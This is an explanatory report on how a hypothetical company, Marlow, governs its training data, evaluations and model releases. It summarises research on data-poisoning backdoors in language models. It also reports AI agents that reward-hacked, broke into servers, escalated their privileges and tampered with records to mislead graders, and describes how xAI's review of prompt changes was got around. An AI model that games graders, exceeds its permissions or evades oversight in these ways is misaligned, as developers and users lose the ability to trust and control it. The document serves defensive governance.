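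The size of the damage is unclear. Rogelberg (2024) put it at $10 million in the headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, but ByteDance called talk of losses in the millions exaggerated and said its commercial projects were unaffected. All these reports predate any ruling, so they establish only what the company alleged the intern did.

If the allegation is right, he changed code, so signing the data would have made no difference. Marlow therefore has its approvers sign a manifest for each training run, listing the hashes of every dataset, the training code, the settings and the grader. The manifest also helps with honest mistakes. OWASP recommends tracking which code, configuration and data produced each model, so that engineers can trace a fault and go back to an earlier version.

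### How few bad documents are enough

Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the training data. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, large models are fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Each standard run used about 20 tokens per weight (a token is a word or part of one), or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double the standard number of tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned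 documents at random through the training text and ran every combination three times.

The documents were meant to teach the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the behaviour was writing gibberish. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, roughly how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly broken. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with the trigger raising perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training.

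The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which matters more to a company like Marlow that starts from someone else's base model. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but included some poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

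The study has limits. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during training. They didn't test whether a backdoor survives the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether behaviour planted through poisoned training data survives later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. In the most effective version, the trigger was an ordinary file path containing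 a particular company's name, which the attacker wouldn't need to plant anywhere. After the clean training, the largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%.

Standard capability tests didn't reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned models scored within a point of the clean ones. Clean training afterwards doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, at least in small models, which settles one of the doubts about the 2025 study for models of that size.

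It doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for this kind of attack. A share of 0.1% here means roughly 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500 in the 4-billion-weight model, using a rare string of characters as the trigger, the success rate fell from 20% to 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the number of documents an attacker needs probably depends a good deal on what they want the model to do.

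*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures general damage to a model by how much worse it becomes at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity is roughly *C* × *ε*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *ε* is the poisoned share of the training text and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. By this measure, damage depends on the poisoned share, so adding clean text can dilute ordinary bad data even when it fails to dilute a backdoor.

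### What a random check would find

Reviewers usually check a collection too large to read in full by reading a random sample. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are bad, and reviewers read 10,000. Each document they read has a 0.0000025 chance of being bad, so the chance that all 10,000 are clean is (1 − 0.0000025)<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 97.5%. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad document is about 2.5%.

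| Documents in the collection | Bad documents | Documents read | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 250 | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| 100 million | 250 | 1.2 million | 95% |
| 10,000 | 250 | 200 | 99% |

Reading 1.2 million documents at a minute each would take one person 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. The reader would also have to recognise a bad document on sight. The gibberish in the 2025 study would be easy to spot, but most of the successful poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a routine repair.

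The bottom row is more encouraging, because Marlow's fine-tuning sets are small enough that the evaluation lead has a good chance of catching an attack of this size in an afternoon.

Knowing where documents came from also makes bad ones easier to find in a large collection. Suppose 1 million of the 100 million documents came from suppliers the company hasn't used before. If all 250 bad documents are in that million, reading 20,000 documents from it will find at least one about 99% of the time. Reading 20,000 from the whole collection would do so only 5% of the time. The advantage disappears if the attacker's documents come through a supplier the company already trusts, so it depends on having few trusted suppliers and watching them closely.

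Inspecting the data afterwards will probably miss a small attack, so a company gains more by reducing the number of identities that can add 250 documents to the store unseen. Separate identities also help once somebody finds a problem. If one malicious rating turns up in the vendor's delivery, Marlow has to discard or recheck the work of all thirty raters because they share a login. With individual logins, it could start with one person's work.

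The sum applies much less to the open web, where an attacker needs no account at Marlow. He can publish his documents and wait for an honest engineer to collect them, with full authority and a valid signature. Access control can limit who chooses the sources, but it can't ensure that what strangers write there is trustworthy. Sampling is still useful despite the sum. If 1% of a vendor's labels are wrong through carelessness, a sample of 500 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

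### Approving the mixture

When a collection contains a small number of poisoned examples, NSA and its partners suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber them, so that the model "forgets" the poison. Results from Souly and colleagues cast doubt on this approach, and a later study found cases in which adding clean data makes the problem worse.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on only those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

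They attribute the effect to the contrast between examples with and without the name. When every example has both the number task and the name, the data doesn't link the German to one more than the other, and training tends to tie it to the task. Adding clean examples of the same task without the name ties it to the name instead. The effect also appeared with examples of reward hacking, where a model games its grader instead of doing the task. These examples came with an instruction asking for reward hacking, and adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

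This happens only when the clean data closely resembles the poisoned data. Unrelated instruction data didn't produce the effect on its own, and the language models in the study were small, with 8 billion weights or fewer. Still, Marlow's vendor delivers this kind of closely matched data, with thousands of similar conversations in one format from many contributors. A batch can pass every test by itself and then create a backdoor when combined with last month's batch.

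The evaluation lead should approve the complete manifest for a run as well as each dataset, because approving datasets individually doesn't amount to approving their mixture. She should also have someone test a model trained on the actual mixture before release, since a trial run on the new batch alone may look harmless.

### Data nobody meant to approve

Bad data can get into training without an attacker. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents came to break into Hugging Face. The report partly covers what the models had learned in training before the break-in.

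In one training task in May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files behind web links. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible as written, because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying, and eventually attempted to break into an internal server that supplied software packages, one of the few systems it could reach.

That attempt failed, but others succeeded. In another task, the agent had to recreate software that it could test from outside but wasn't supposed to read. It found a weakness that let it read the original, copied the answer and earned a reward. In a third case, a web page lacked a control that the task required, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the value directly. OpenAI says the model received rewards in cases like these, which can reinforce the behaviour.

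When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common during training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the break-in. This increase is what one would expect if the rewards caused it, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the model was also becoming more capable. The training program could learn from these attempts without anyone approving them.

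A reviewer who read only the software task and its grader might have approved both, because the instructions were clear and a copied answer does match the original. The fault lay in what the agent could access while it worked. For reinforcement learning, reviewers should therefore approve the task, the grader and the environment together, including the tools, the network access and the permissions of the identity that the attempts run under. That identity should not be able to access the reference answers or change the grader.

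Marlow's approvers can also require someone to solve each task before it goes into training, using the same tools and permissions the model will have. The spreadsheet task would have failed this check immediately. A task that passes can still break later, such as when a server goes down. OpenAI blames unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations for some of its trouble, and says the scale of its runs makes it hard to keep every problem solvable in the intended way. So the check has to run again during training, and the program should drop attempts from any period when a required tool was down.

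Deciding which successful attempts to reward is harder because, as OpenAI points out, a shortcut is sometimes what the user wants. The record of purpose from step 2 can help if it states which shortcuts are acceptable for that task. The training program can then withhold the reward whenever an attempt touches a system outside the list, until a reviewer has looked at the attempt. Reviewers should also read the first success on any task the model had repeatedly failed, since the model may have found a way around the task.

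OpenAI's plans include stronger filters for synthetic data that could reinforce misaligned behaviour, wider use of rewards that discourage it, and predefined thresholds for intervening in a training run. The filters matter because a model that has learned to cheat may later generate training data for its successor. Rewards also keep changing a model's weights while people discuss what to do, which is why the thresholds are important.

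Marlow also saves a copy of the weights before each new batch of tasks and stores it with the signed manifest. If a reviewer discovers on Thursday that the model has been earning rewards for cheating since Tuesday, the team can remove the faulty tasks and restart training from Monday's copy.

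## Changing evaluations and their pass marks

After restarting from Monday's copy, Marlow still has to test whether the retrained model is fit to release. It uses two kinds of test. A quality test measures something customers want, such as correct answers about refunds, and the model has to score above the pass mark. A danger test measures something nobody wants from a support agent, such as skill at breaking into computers. A score above the danger threshold stops the release until the company adds safeguards. People who want the release therefore gain from higher quality scores and lower danger scores.

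### Six parts that can change separately

Marlow's inventory included the test questions, the reference answers, the scoring program and the pass marks. It left out three other things that a result depends on: how much effort and which tools the model gets, which runs count, and the written policy on what happens after each result. Under Marlow's rules, any change that could weaken a check needs two approvers from outside the team that would benefit from the change.

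| Part | A change that could move the outcome | Who proposes | Which two people approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Striking out a task as broken | Anyone who finds a fault, including an agent | Evaluation lead and a subject expert who hasn't seen the scores |
| Grader | Accepting answers in a second format | An engineer who works on the tests | Evaluation lead and an engineer from outside the research team |
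| Pass mark | Raising a danger threshold from 50% to 60% | Evaluation lead | Head of customer support and an outside adviser |
| Effort and tools | Cutting the time the model has for each task | Research lead, who knows what the model can use | Evaluation lead and the outside adviser |
| Runs that count | Reporting the average of five runs instead of the best | Evaluation lead, before the first run | Head of customer support and the outside adviser |
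| Written policy | Replacing "stop the release" with "inform the chief executive" | Chief executive | Two directors who don't work for the company |

If an approver proposes a change herself, somebody else takes her place.

The research team can propose changes, because it often knows best why a test isn't working properly. As with training data, though, it shouldn't approve them alone. Most parts of an evaluation can be designed in several defensible ways, and a team with a release date to meet will tend to find the convenient option persuasive, even if everyone on it is honest.

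Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates how much these choices matter. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the model scored 55.1% at low effort, 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at maximum. More effort doesn't always help, since on another test, MCP-Atlas, the model scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum.

The choice of tools can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to make low-level code run faster, and a 300-fold speedup counts as 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts. That was more than twice its result with the standard scaffold, so the standard result was below 214-fold and did not reach the threshold.

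Companies must also choose which runs to count. For most capability scores, Anthropic averages five trials. For its tests of dangerous abilities, it often reports the highest score any version of the model reached during training. Both choices make sense, because an average reflects the performance customers typically get, while a single success can be enough to reveal a dangerous ability. But a company that could choose between the two methods after seeing the scores could pick whichever one supported releasing the model.

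Anthropic also changed the threshold for a trial in which biologists use the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Experts count the protocol's critical failures, out of a possible 18. Anthropic used to treat an average below 4.5 failures (25%) as an important warning sign. After more analysis and expert advice, it lowered the figure to 1.8 (10%), which it considers closer to the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory.

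The change makes the warning harder to set off. It didn't affect Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures, but a later model whose users average three failures would have triggered the old warning but not the new one. Anthropic published both figures and its reason, so outsiders can judge the change.

### Why a company can't freeze its tests

Two corrections made in 2026 are good reasons not to forbid every change to a test once it is in use, even though a ban would be the simplest protection.

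Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem, and Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the dataset, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported a final count of errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of these problems and removed 12 in the version of 12 June.

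backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The faulty version was therefore still fairly useful for comparing models, but much less useful for testing them against a fixed threshold, because correcting the benchmark could move an unchanged model from under 50% in May to over 50% in June.

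Epoch kept the old version available, gave the new one its own number and recalculated scores for some earlier models. It also discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers need to know this because a developer that can see test problems has an advantage.

The other correction concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

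In one case the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix with any other name failed. If no honest solver could pass any of the 82 problems, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. Some of that score may have come from memory, since every model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

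The audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was good at finding correct answers that the tests rejected but would tend to miss wrong answers that the tests accepted. Fixing only what such an audit finds will raise scores. Higher scores err on the side of caution in a test of how dangerous a model is, but they favour the developer in a test of quality.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro. Its reasons were good, but it also stood to gain from the switch. In Anthropic's table, GPT-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.5 on the old test by 80.0% to 80.9%. Earlier in the month of the switch, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) had claimed the industry's highest score on the new test. An outside source, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, also labels the old test "Flawed".

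### A model that drops below the threshold

Suppose Marlow's new model solves 104 of 200 tasks on a danger test, or 52%. The threshold is 50%, so the release stops. A researcher then reports that 20 of the tasks are broken, and the evaluation lead removes them. The model had solved 16 of those 20, so its score falls to 88 of 180, or 48.9%. The release can now go ahead, although the model's abilities haven't changed.

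| What Marlow strikes out | New score | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 104 of 200 = 52.0% | Stopped |
| 20 tasks, 16 of them solved | 88 of 180 = 48.9% | Allowed |
| 20 tasks, 10 of them solved | 94 of 180 = 52.2% | Stopped |
| 10 tasks, all of them solved | 94 of 190 = 49.5% | Allowed |

Striking out tasks lowers the score whenever the model solved a larger share of them than of the whole test. Here the model had solved 80% of the struck tasks and 52% of the test. If Marlow had picked 20 tasks at random, the chance of getting 16 or more solved ones would have been about 0.7%. That is a good reason to examine how people found the faults. It doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because some faults make a task easier, such as accidentally revealing the answer.

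The bottom row shows how an honest search can mislead. Suppose 10% of the tasks are broken, whether or not the model solved them. A researcher who is surprised by the high score checks only the 104 solved tasks and finds about 10 broken ones. Removing them puts the model below the threshold, even though every judgement is correct. If he had checked all 200 tasks, he would have found about 20 broken ones, roughly half of them solved, and the score would barely have changed.

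Marlow can prevent most of this by writing down its criteria before the first run and having the approvers sign them. The criteria should define what counts as a broken task, require any search for faults to cover both solved and unsolved tasks, and include a rule for close results. With 200 tasks and a score near 50%, the standard error (the typical size of the random variation) is about 3.5 percentage points, so neither 52% nor 48.9% is clearly different from 50%. If the policy counts any score above 45% as over the threshold, the correction doesn't change the outcome, and nobody gains by arguing for it.

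Anthropic did register criteria in advance for another biology trial, in which 20 people with doctorates planned new laboratory work with or without the model's help. The result would count as crossing the threshold only if the group with the model did significantly better and at least some of its members succeeded fully. That group scored about twice as high, but the experts didn't broadly agree that any plan was likely to succeed. If Anthropic had added the second condition after seeing the scores, readers would have had reason to be suspicious.

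Anthropic set no threshold beforehand for a more important judgement, whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Eleven said replacement was unlikely within three months, even with better tools. Three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Some of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views. It then reported a final result in which none of the 16 thought replacement was likely within three months.

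The clarifications may well have been accurate, but following up only on the answers on one side can move the count in only one direction. It's safer to decide in advance to follow up with everyone or no one.

Marlow also gives each version of the tasks and grader its own number and fingerprint, never overwrites an old version, and reports both results, 52% on version 1 and 48.9% on version 2. The record should also include how scores were corrected, because the method can change the result. Using a better check for cheating on its own BrowseComp results, Anthropic found 3 more improper solutions in one set-up of this web research test and 11 in another. It marked the 3 as wrong without rerunning them. It reran the 11 with the leaked answers blocked, and 8 were still correct. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered that set-up's score by nearly four times as much.

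After a correction, Marlow reruns older models on the new version and must also recalculate the threshold. Suppose it had chosen 50% because human experts solved 100 of the 200 tasks. If the experts had solved 15 of the 20 removed tasks, their score is now 85 of 180, or 47.2%. The model's 48.9% is above the experts' score again, so the release stays stopped.

The last safeguard is a reviewer who doesn't know which way a change would move the score. She receives the 20 reported tasks mixed with 60 others drawn at random, without the model's answers, and decides which are broken. The random tasks are included because the proposer would otherwise choose everything she reviews. If she finds nearly as many faults among the 60, the whole test needs checking. An expert may sometimes guess which tasks a model would solve, so this reduces bias but doesn't remove it.

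### Keeping the tested model away from the answers

None of these rules helps if the model can change the test while taking it. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that models in its cyber evaluations had looked for existing solutions instead of solving the tasks. Some also tried to deceive the automatic graders about how they got their answers, for instance by tampering with their own records. In the cases OpenAI found, the tampering didn't affect the logs that its graders and monitors use. OpenAI saw little sign that models tried to deceive human reviewers.

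Tasks that may be impossible made this worse. In one of these tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Unsolved tasks aren't necessarily impossible, but removing those that are makes the score more accurate and gives agents less reason to look for a way around the test.

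As in training, an attempt should run under an identity that can only read the task and write to its own workspace. A model that can write to the grader can make every answer count as correct. If it can write to the reference answers, it can replace the right answer with its own, and even a grader that works perfectly will accept it. The model shouldn't be able to read the reference answers either, since it could copy them.

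Marlow therefore runs the grader on a separate machine, under a different identity, after the attempt has ended. The grader works on a copy of the model's submission and treats it as untrusted, because it could contain code or text meant to mislead the grader.

The inventory showed that Marlow's research agent also has write access to these files. If the agent runs on the new model, that model can change its own test before taking it.

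### Models that work on their own evaluations

Two large developers have described using models this way. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug its evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems. It warned that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the systems that measure it. Anthropic didn't consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6 because it thought its standard training was unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals of that kind, and it had found no evidence of them in this model. It expects the risk to grow as teams accept code changes they don't fully understand, and says it is developing mitigations.

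OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.3-Codex, published in the same month, describes using early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and "diagnose test results and evaluations". The announcement presents this as a way to work faster, and doesn't specify which evaluations were involved or mention any risk to them. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) cautioned against headlines saying that the model built itself, since other software companies use AI for similar jobs. That correction is fair, but even ordinary debugging can change an evaluation's score.

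*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticises Anthropic for acknowledging the circularity without resolving it. The criticism is partly fair, because if the model helped repair the tests, a clean result on them is weaker evidence that the repairs were sound, though it is still some evidence. Anthropic also had outside testers, and the first of its reasons, which concerns how it trains models, doesn't depend on the scores.

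The debate about hidden goals also leaves out the more ordinary problem that a model can break a grader by mistake. Suppose a scoring program rejects some correct answers because they contain stray spaces. The model changes the program to ignore all spaces, so the program now also accepts answers that are wrong because of their spacing. The score goes up, and everyone believes the change only fixed a bug.

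Keeping models out of the work altogether would also have drawbacks. When Anthropic tried using Claude to compare results across its autonomy tests, the analysis revealed grading failures and showed that Opus 4.6 had broken the rules in two parts of the code-speed test. People had discovered the previous model's rule-breaking only by reading transcripts by hand.

At Marlow, the research agent may propose a repair to a grader but can no longer install one. Before approving a repair, the evaluation lead runs the new grader on 100 stored answers that people have marked as right or wrong, and she must explain any verdict that changes. The agent can't see those answers, because it could otherwise write a repair that fits them but fails elsewhere. Whenever it works on tests, the agent runs on the previous model rather than the candidate. The two models may still share blind spots, so human approvers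 are still needed.

### Who can amend the safety policy

A company can change the outcome without changing any task or threshold by rewriting the policy that sets out what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are policies of this kind.

When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, specialist teams reported on the model's capabilities and a separate team criticised their work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decided which safeguards the model needed. Under the version of the policy then in force, the same two people proposed amendments, but the board of directors had to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its members. Anthropic replaced that version later the same month.

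OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, oversees the framework and advises the company's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises the company's safety practices. Under the April 2025 version, the advisory group reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides. The board can reverse the decision.

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to two-person approval than OpenAI's, because an amendment needs the board's consent before it takes effect. OpenAI's board has to notice an amendment and object to it to stop it. Neither arrangement removes the chief executive's influence, and a board that wants the release as much as he does may approve whatever he proposes.

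Small edits to a policy deserve the same attention as rewrites. Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. The first version of the Opus 4.6 system card left out the word "frontier", which made the promise sound broader than it was. Anthropic restored the word four days after the card's first correction and recorded the edit in a public changelog. If readers had had no earlier text to compare, they couldn't have known whether Anthropic was fixing a mistake or narrowing its promise.

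Marlow keeps every version of its policy for this reason. It also applies amendments only to models whose tests haven't started, so nobody can loosen the policy to help a particular model pass.

### Validation by people with no stake in the result

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for longer. They use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and the staff who build or use a model gain when it passes. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, which called for validation by people who were not responsible for developing or using the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the testing if an independent party critically reviewed it.

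According to the guidance, validators need independence, the skill to find faults and enough standing in the company to get them fixed. They can be employees of the bank, which gives them full access to its systems, while government supervisors check from outside that the arrangement works. Marlow's evaluation lead meets the first two conditions, but whether she meets the third depends on what happens when she says no to a release a week before it is due.

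AI developers have mostly relied on their own staff, inviting outsiders for particular questions. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the AI policy commentator Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic for its openness but called for "independent third-party evaluators with real authority". The copy on the forum LessWrong adds that outside testers get only days with a new model. That is too little time to check a large test for broken tasks, since OpenAI needed at least six engineers to check each of 138 tasks.

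Outsiders have also reviewed a company's conclusions after a release. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the model was very unlikely to be hiding misaligned goals. METR used Anthropic's documents, outside research and its own tests. A review like this can expose a weak argument, but it comes too late to settle before the release whether removing 20 tasks was justified.

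In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research speed is a start, but it doesn't show that outsiders can follow an evaluation while it is running.

An embedded evaluator meets the bank regulators' condition on incentives better than an employee does, although her organisation may hesitate to offend a developer it depends on for access. Her influence is harder to judge, because an AI developer that has only made a pledge can withdraw it, while a bank that ignores its validators has to answer to a supervisor.

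To check a case like the 104 of 200, she would need the original tasks, both versions of the grader, the signed criteria and a record of each task that Marlow struck out. Her account should have read-only access to all of these. She would also need to know the release date early enough to object, and to have someone outside management to report to if the company went ahead anyway.

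## Introducing models and releasing them

Once Marlow's retrained model passes its tests, somebody has to release it. The support agent's behavior also depends on its system prompt, the filters that block unsafe answers and the list of permitted tools, and an engineer can change any of these in a minute without retraining the model. Marlow therefore counts any change to what a running agent does as a release, however small the edit.

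### Five kinds of release

| Change | Who proposes | Who approves | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring in a model from outside | Research lead | Evaluation lead | An account that can only copy approved files into the model store |
| Open a new model to staff | Research lead | Evaluation lead | The deployment service |
| Launch a model to customers | Research lead or head of sales | Evaluation lead | The deployment service |
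| Change the system prompt | Anyone, including an agent | Head of customer support, whose staff deal with bad answers | The deployment service |
| Switch off or loosen a safeguard | Anyone who finds it blocking good answers | Evaluation lead and the outside adviser | The deployment service |

The deployment service is a program with its own narrow account, and only that account can change the live system.

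Releasing a model to staff needs the same approval as a public launch because staff can usually give the model more access than customers can. Marlow's customers can only type questions, whereas OpenAI's employees can let an internally deployed model use the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to a summary of the risk policy that OpenAI published in November 2026.

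A model from outside needs checking before anyone loads it. Files in some model formats can run code when opened, so Marlow accepts only formats that can't. It also compares the file's hash with the one the publisher posted. Neither step would reveal a backdoor like those in Hu and colleagues' models, so Marlow only uses models from a few trusted publishers.

If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, Marlow has no file to hash, and the supplier could change the model overnight. Marlow therefore asks for a fixed version and reruns a short set of tests every day.

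Loosening a safeguard counts as switching it off because the effect can be the same. Suppose a filter blocks any answer with a risk score above 0.7. If someone raises the limit to 0.99, the filter blocks almost nothing, even though the settings page still shows it as on.

### A gate that loads only approved files

Marlow's rules would do little if the live system loaded whatever file it found in a folder. A release goes through six steps instead.

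1. The build job packs the model file, system prompt, filter settings and tool list into one bundle and calculates its hash.
2. The job adds an entry to the registry, a database of every version Marlow has built. The entry contains the bundle's hash, the signed manifest of the data and code behind the model, the test results, and the names of everyone who trained the model or proposed the release.
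3. The approver reads the entry, adds who may use the bundle and when the approval expires, and signs it.
4. The deployment service recalculates the hash, verifies the signature and confirms that the signer isn't one of the people named in the entry. If any check fails, the present version keeps running.
5. The service repeats these checks every time it restarts or copies the bundle to another server.
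6. Once a week, the security officer compares what is running with the registry.

Marlow signs whole bundles because parts that are safe separately may not be safe together. Three models, four prompts, five tool lists and two filter settings make 14 parts, which can be combined into 120 different agents. An approver who signed each part separately would allow all 120, most of them untested.

The test results must include the hash of the tested model, or a team could attach last month's good results to this month's model. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because engineers often compress a model after testing to make it cheaper to run, and compression changes how the model answers. The compressed file has a different hash, so the service rejects it until somebody tests it.

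None of this helps unless every change has to pass through the gate.

### Three ways around the gate

The most common gap is a prompt stored outside the gate. Many companies keep the prompt in a database or on a settings page so that staff can adjust it quickly, and the agent loads the latest version whenever a conversation starts. At Marlow, the research lead, the build job and the pilot agent can all edit the prompt. Three more identities can take over one of those, so six of the eight can change what the agent tells customers. Putting the prompt in the signed bundle closes this gap, though even a spelling correction then needs a signature.

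Another gap is that some code-hosting services let administrators skip a required review unless someone removes that exception. The platform administrator could also add his own key to the deployment service's list of trusted keys and then sign releases himself, so Marlow requires two approvers for any change to that list.

The last gap is an emergency route, such as a script written in a hurry that loads files without any checks. Marlow already lets one person on duty restore an earlier version, and the script for this should go through the same deployment service, so that it can load only already approved bundles. The registry also needs a way to mark an approval as withdrawn. Otherwise the signature on an old version with a known weakness would still be valid, and an attacker could restore that version. The security officer counts how often people use the emergency route, because if 25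 of 40 releases in a quarter went through it, it would have become Marlow's usual release process.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

In May 2025, someone bypassed the review process for prompt changes at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot Grok, which answers users of the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The edited prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its internal policies. The company investigated and reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

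xAI acknowledged that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", but it didn't explain how. The person may have edited the live prompt directly, used an administrator's exception or taken an emergency route. All three fit the statement, and each needs a different repair.

The company promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Newsday reports that the company also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. Publication helps only if the public file is the one the bot loads. The company also promised a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss. Such a team can shorten an incident, but users will have seen some bad answers before the team notices.

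The review had also failed about three months earlier. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved prompt change.

It is harder to tell whether the repairs held after May. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed an update to code that fed into the bot. xAI didn't call the update unauthorised, so the incident doesn't show that anyone got past the new checks, but it suggests that checking only the prompt isn't enough, because other code can change the bot's answers just as much.

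xAI also blamed the May change for answers in which Grok doubted how many Jews the Nazis murdered, a subject far from South African politics. An approver should therefore test a new prompt on unrelated subjects as well as the one it mentions.

### An approval that shrinks when the evidence changes

Even a sound approval can go out of date, because it depends on tests run under particular conditions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes recalculating an agent's permissions whenever the evidence behind them changes. The person in charge sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Within that ceiling, the system calculates the agent's effective authority, which is what it may do at present.

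Evidence such as a test result counts only if it is valid, meaning genuine and still current, and applicable, meaning that the present state of the agent and its surroundings matches the assumptions behind the test. The evidence that counts supports claims such as "this agent can trade safely on its own", and a policy turns the supported claims into limits. An agent can therefore lose permissions without changing, because a change in its surroundings can mean an old test is no longer applicable.

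Whenever the agent's effective authority changes, a counter called the epoch goes up by one. Every approved action carries the epoch in which the system approved it, and a checkpoint rejects any action from an earlier epoch. In one of Shajari's examples, the system approves an order in epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit and starts epoch 42. Without the checkpoint, the program handling the queue could still submit the order.

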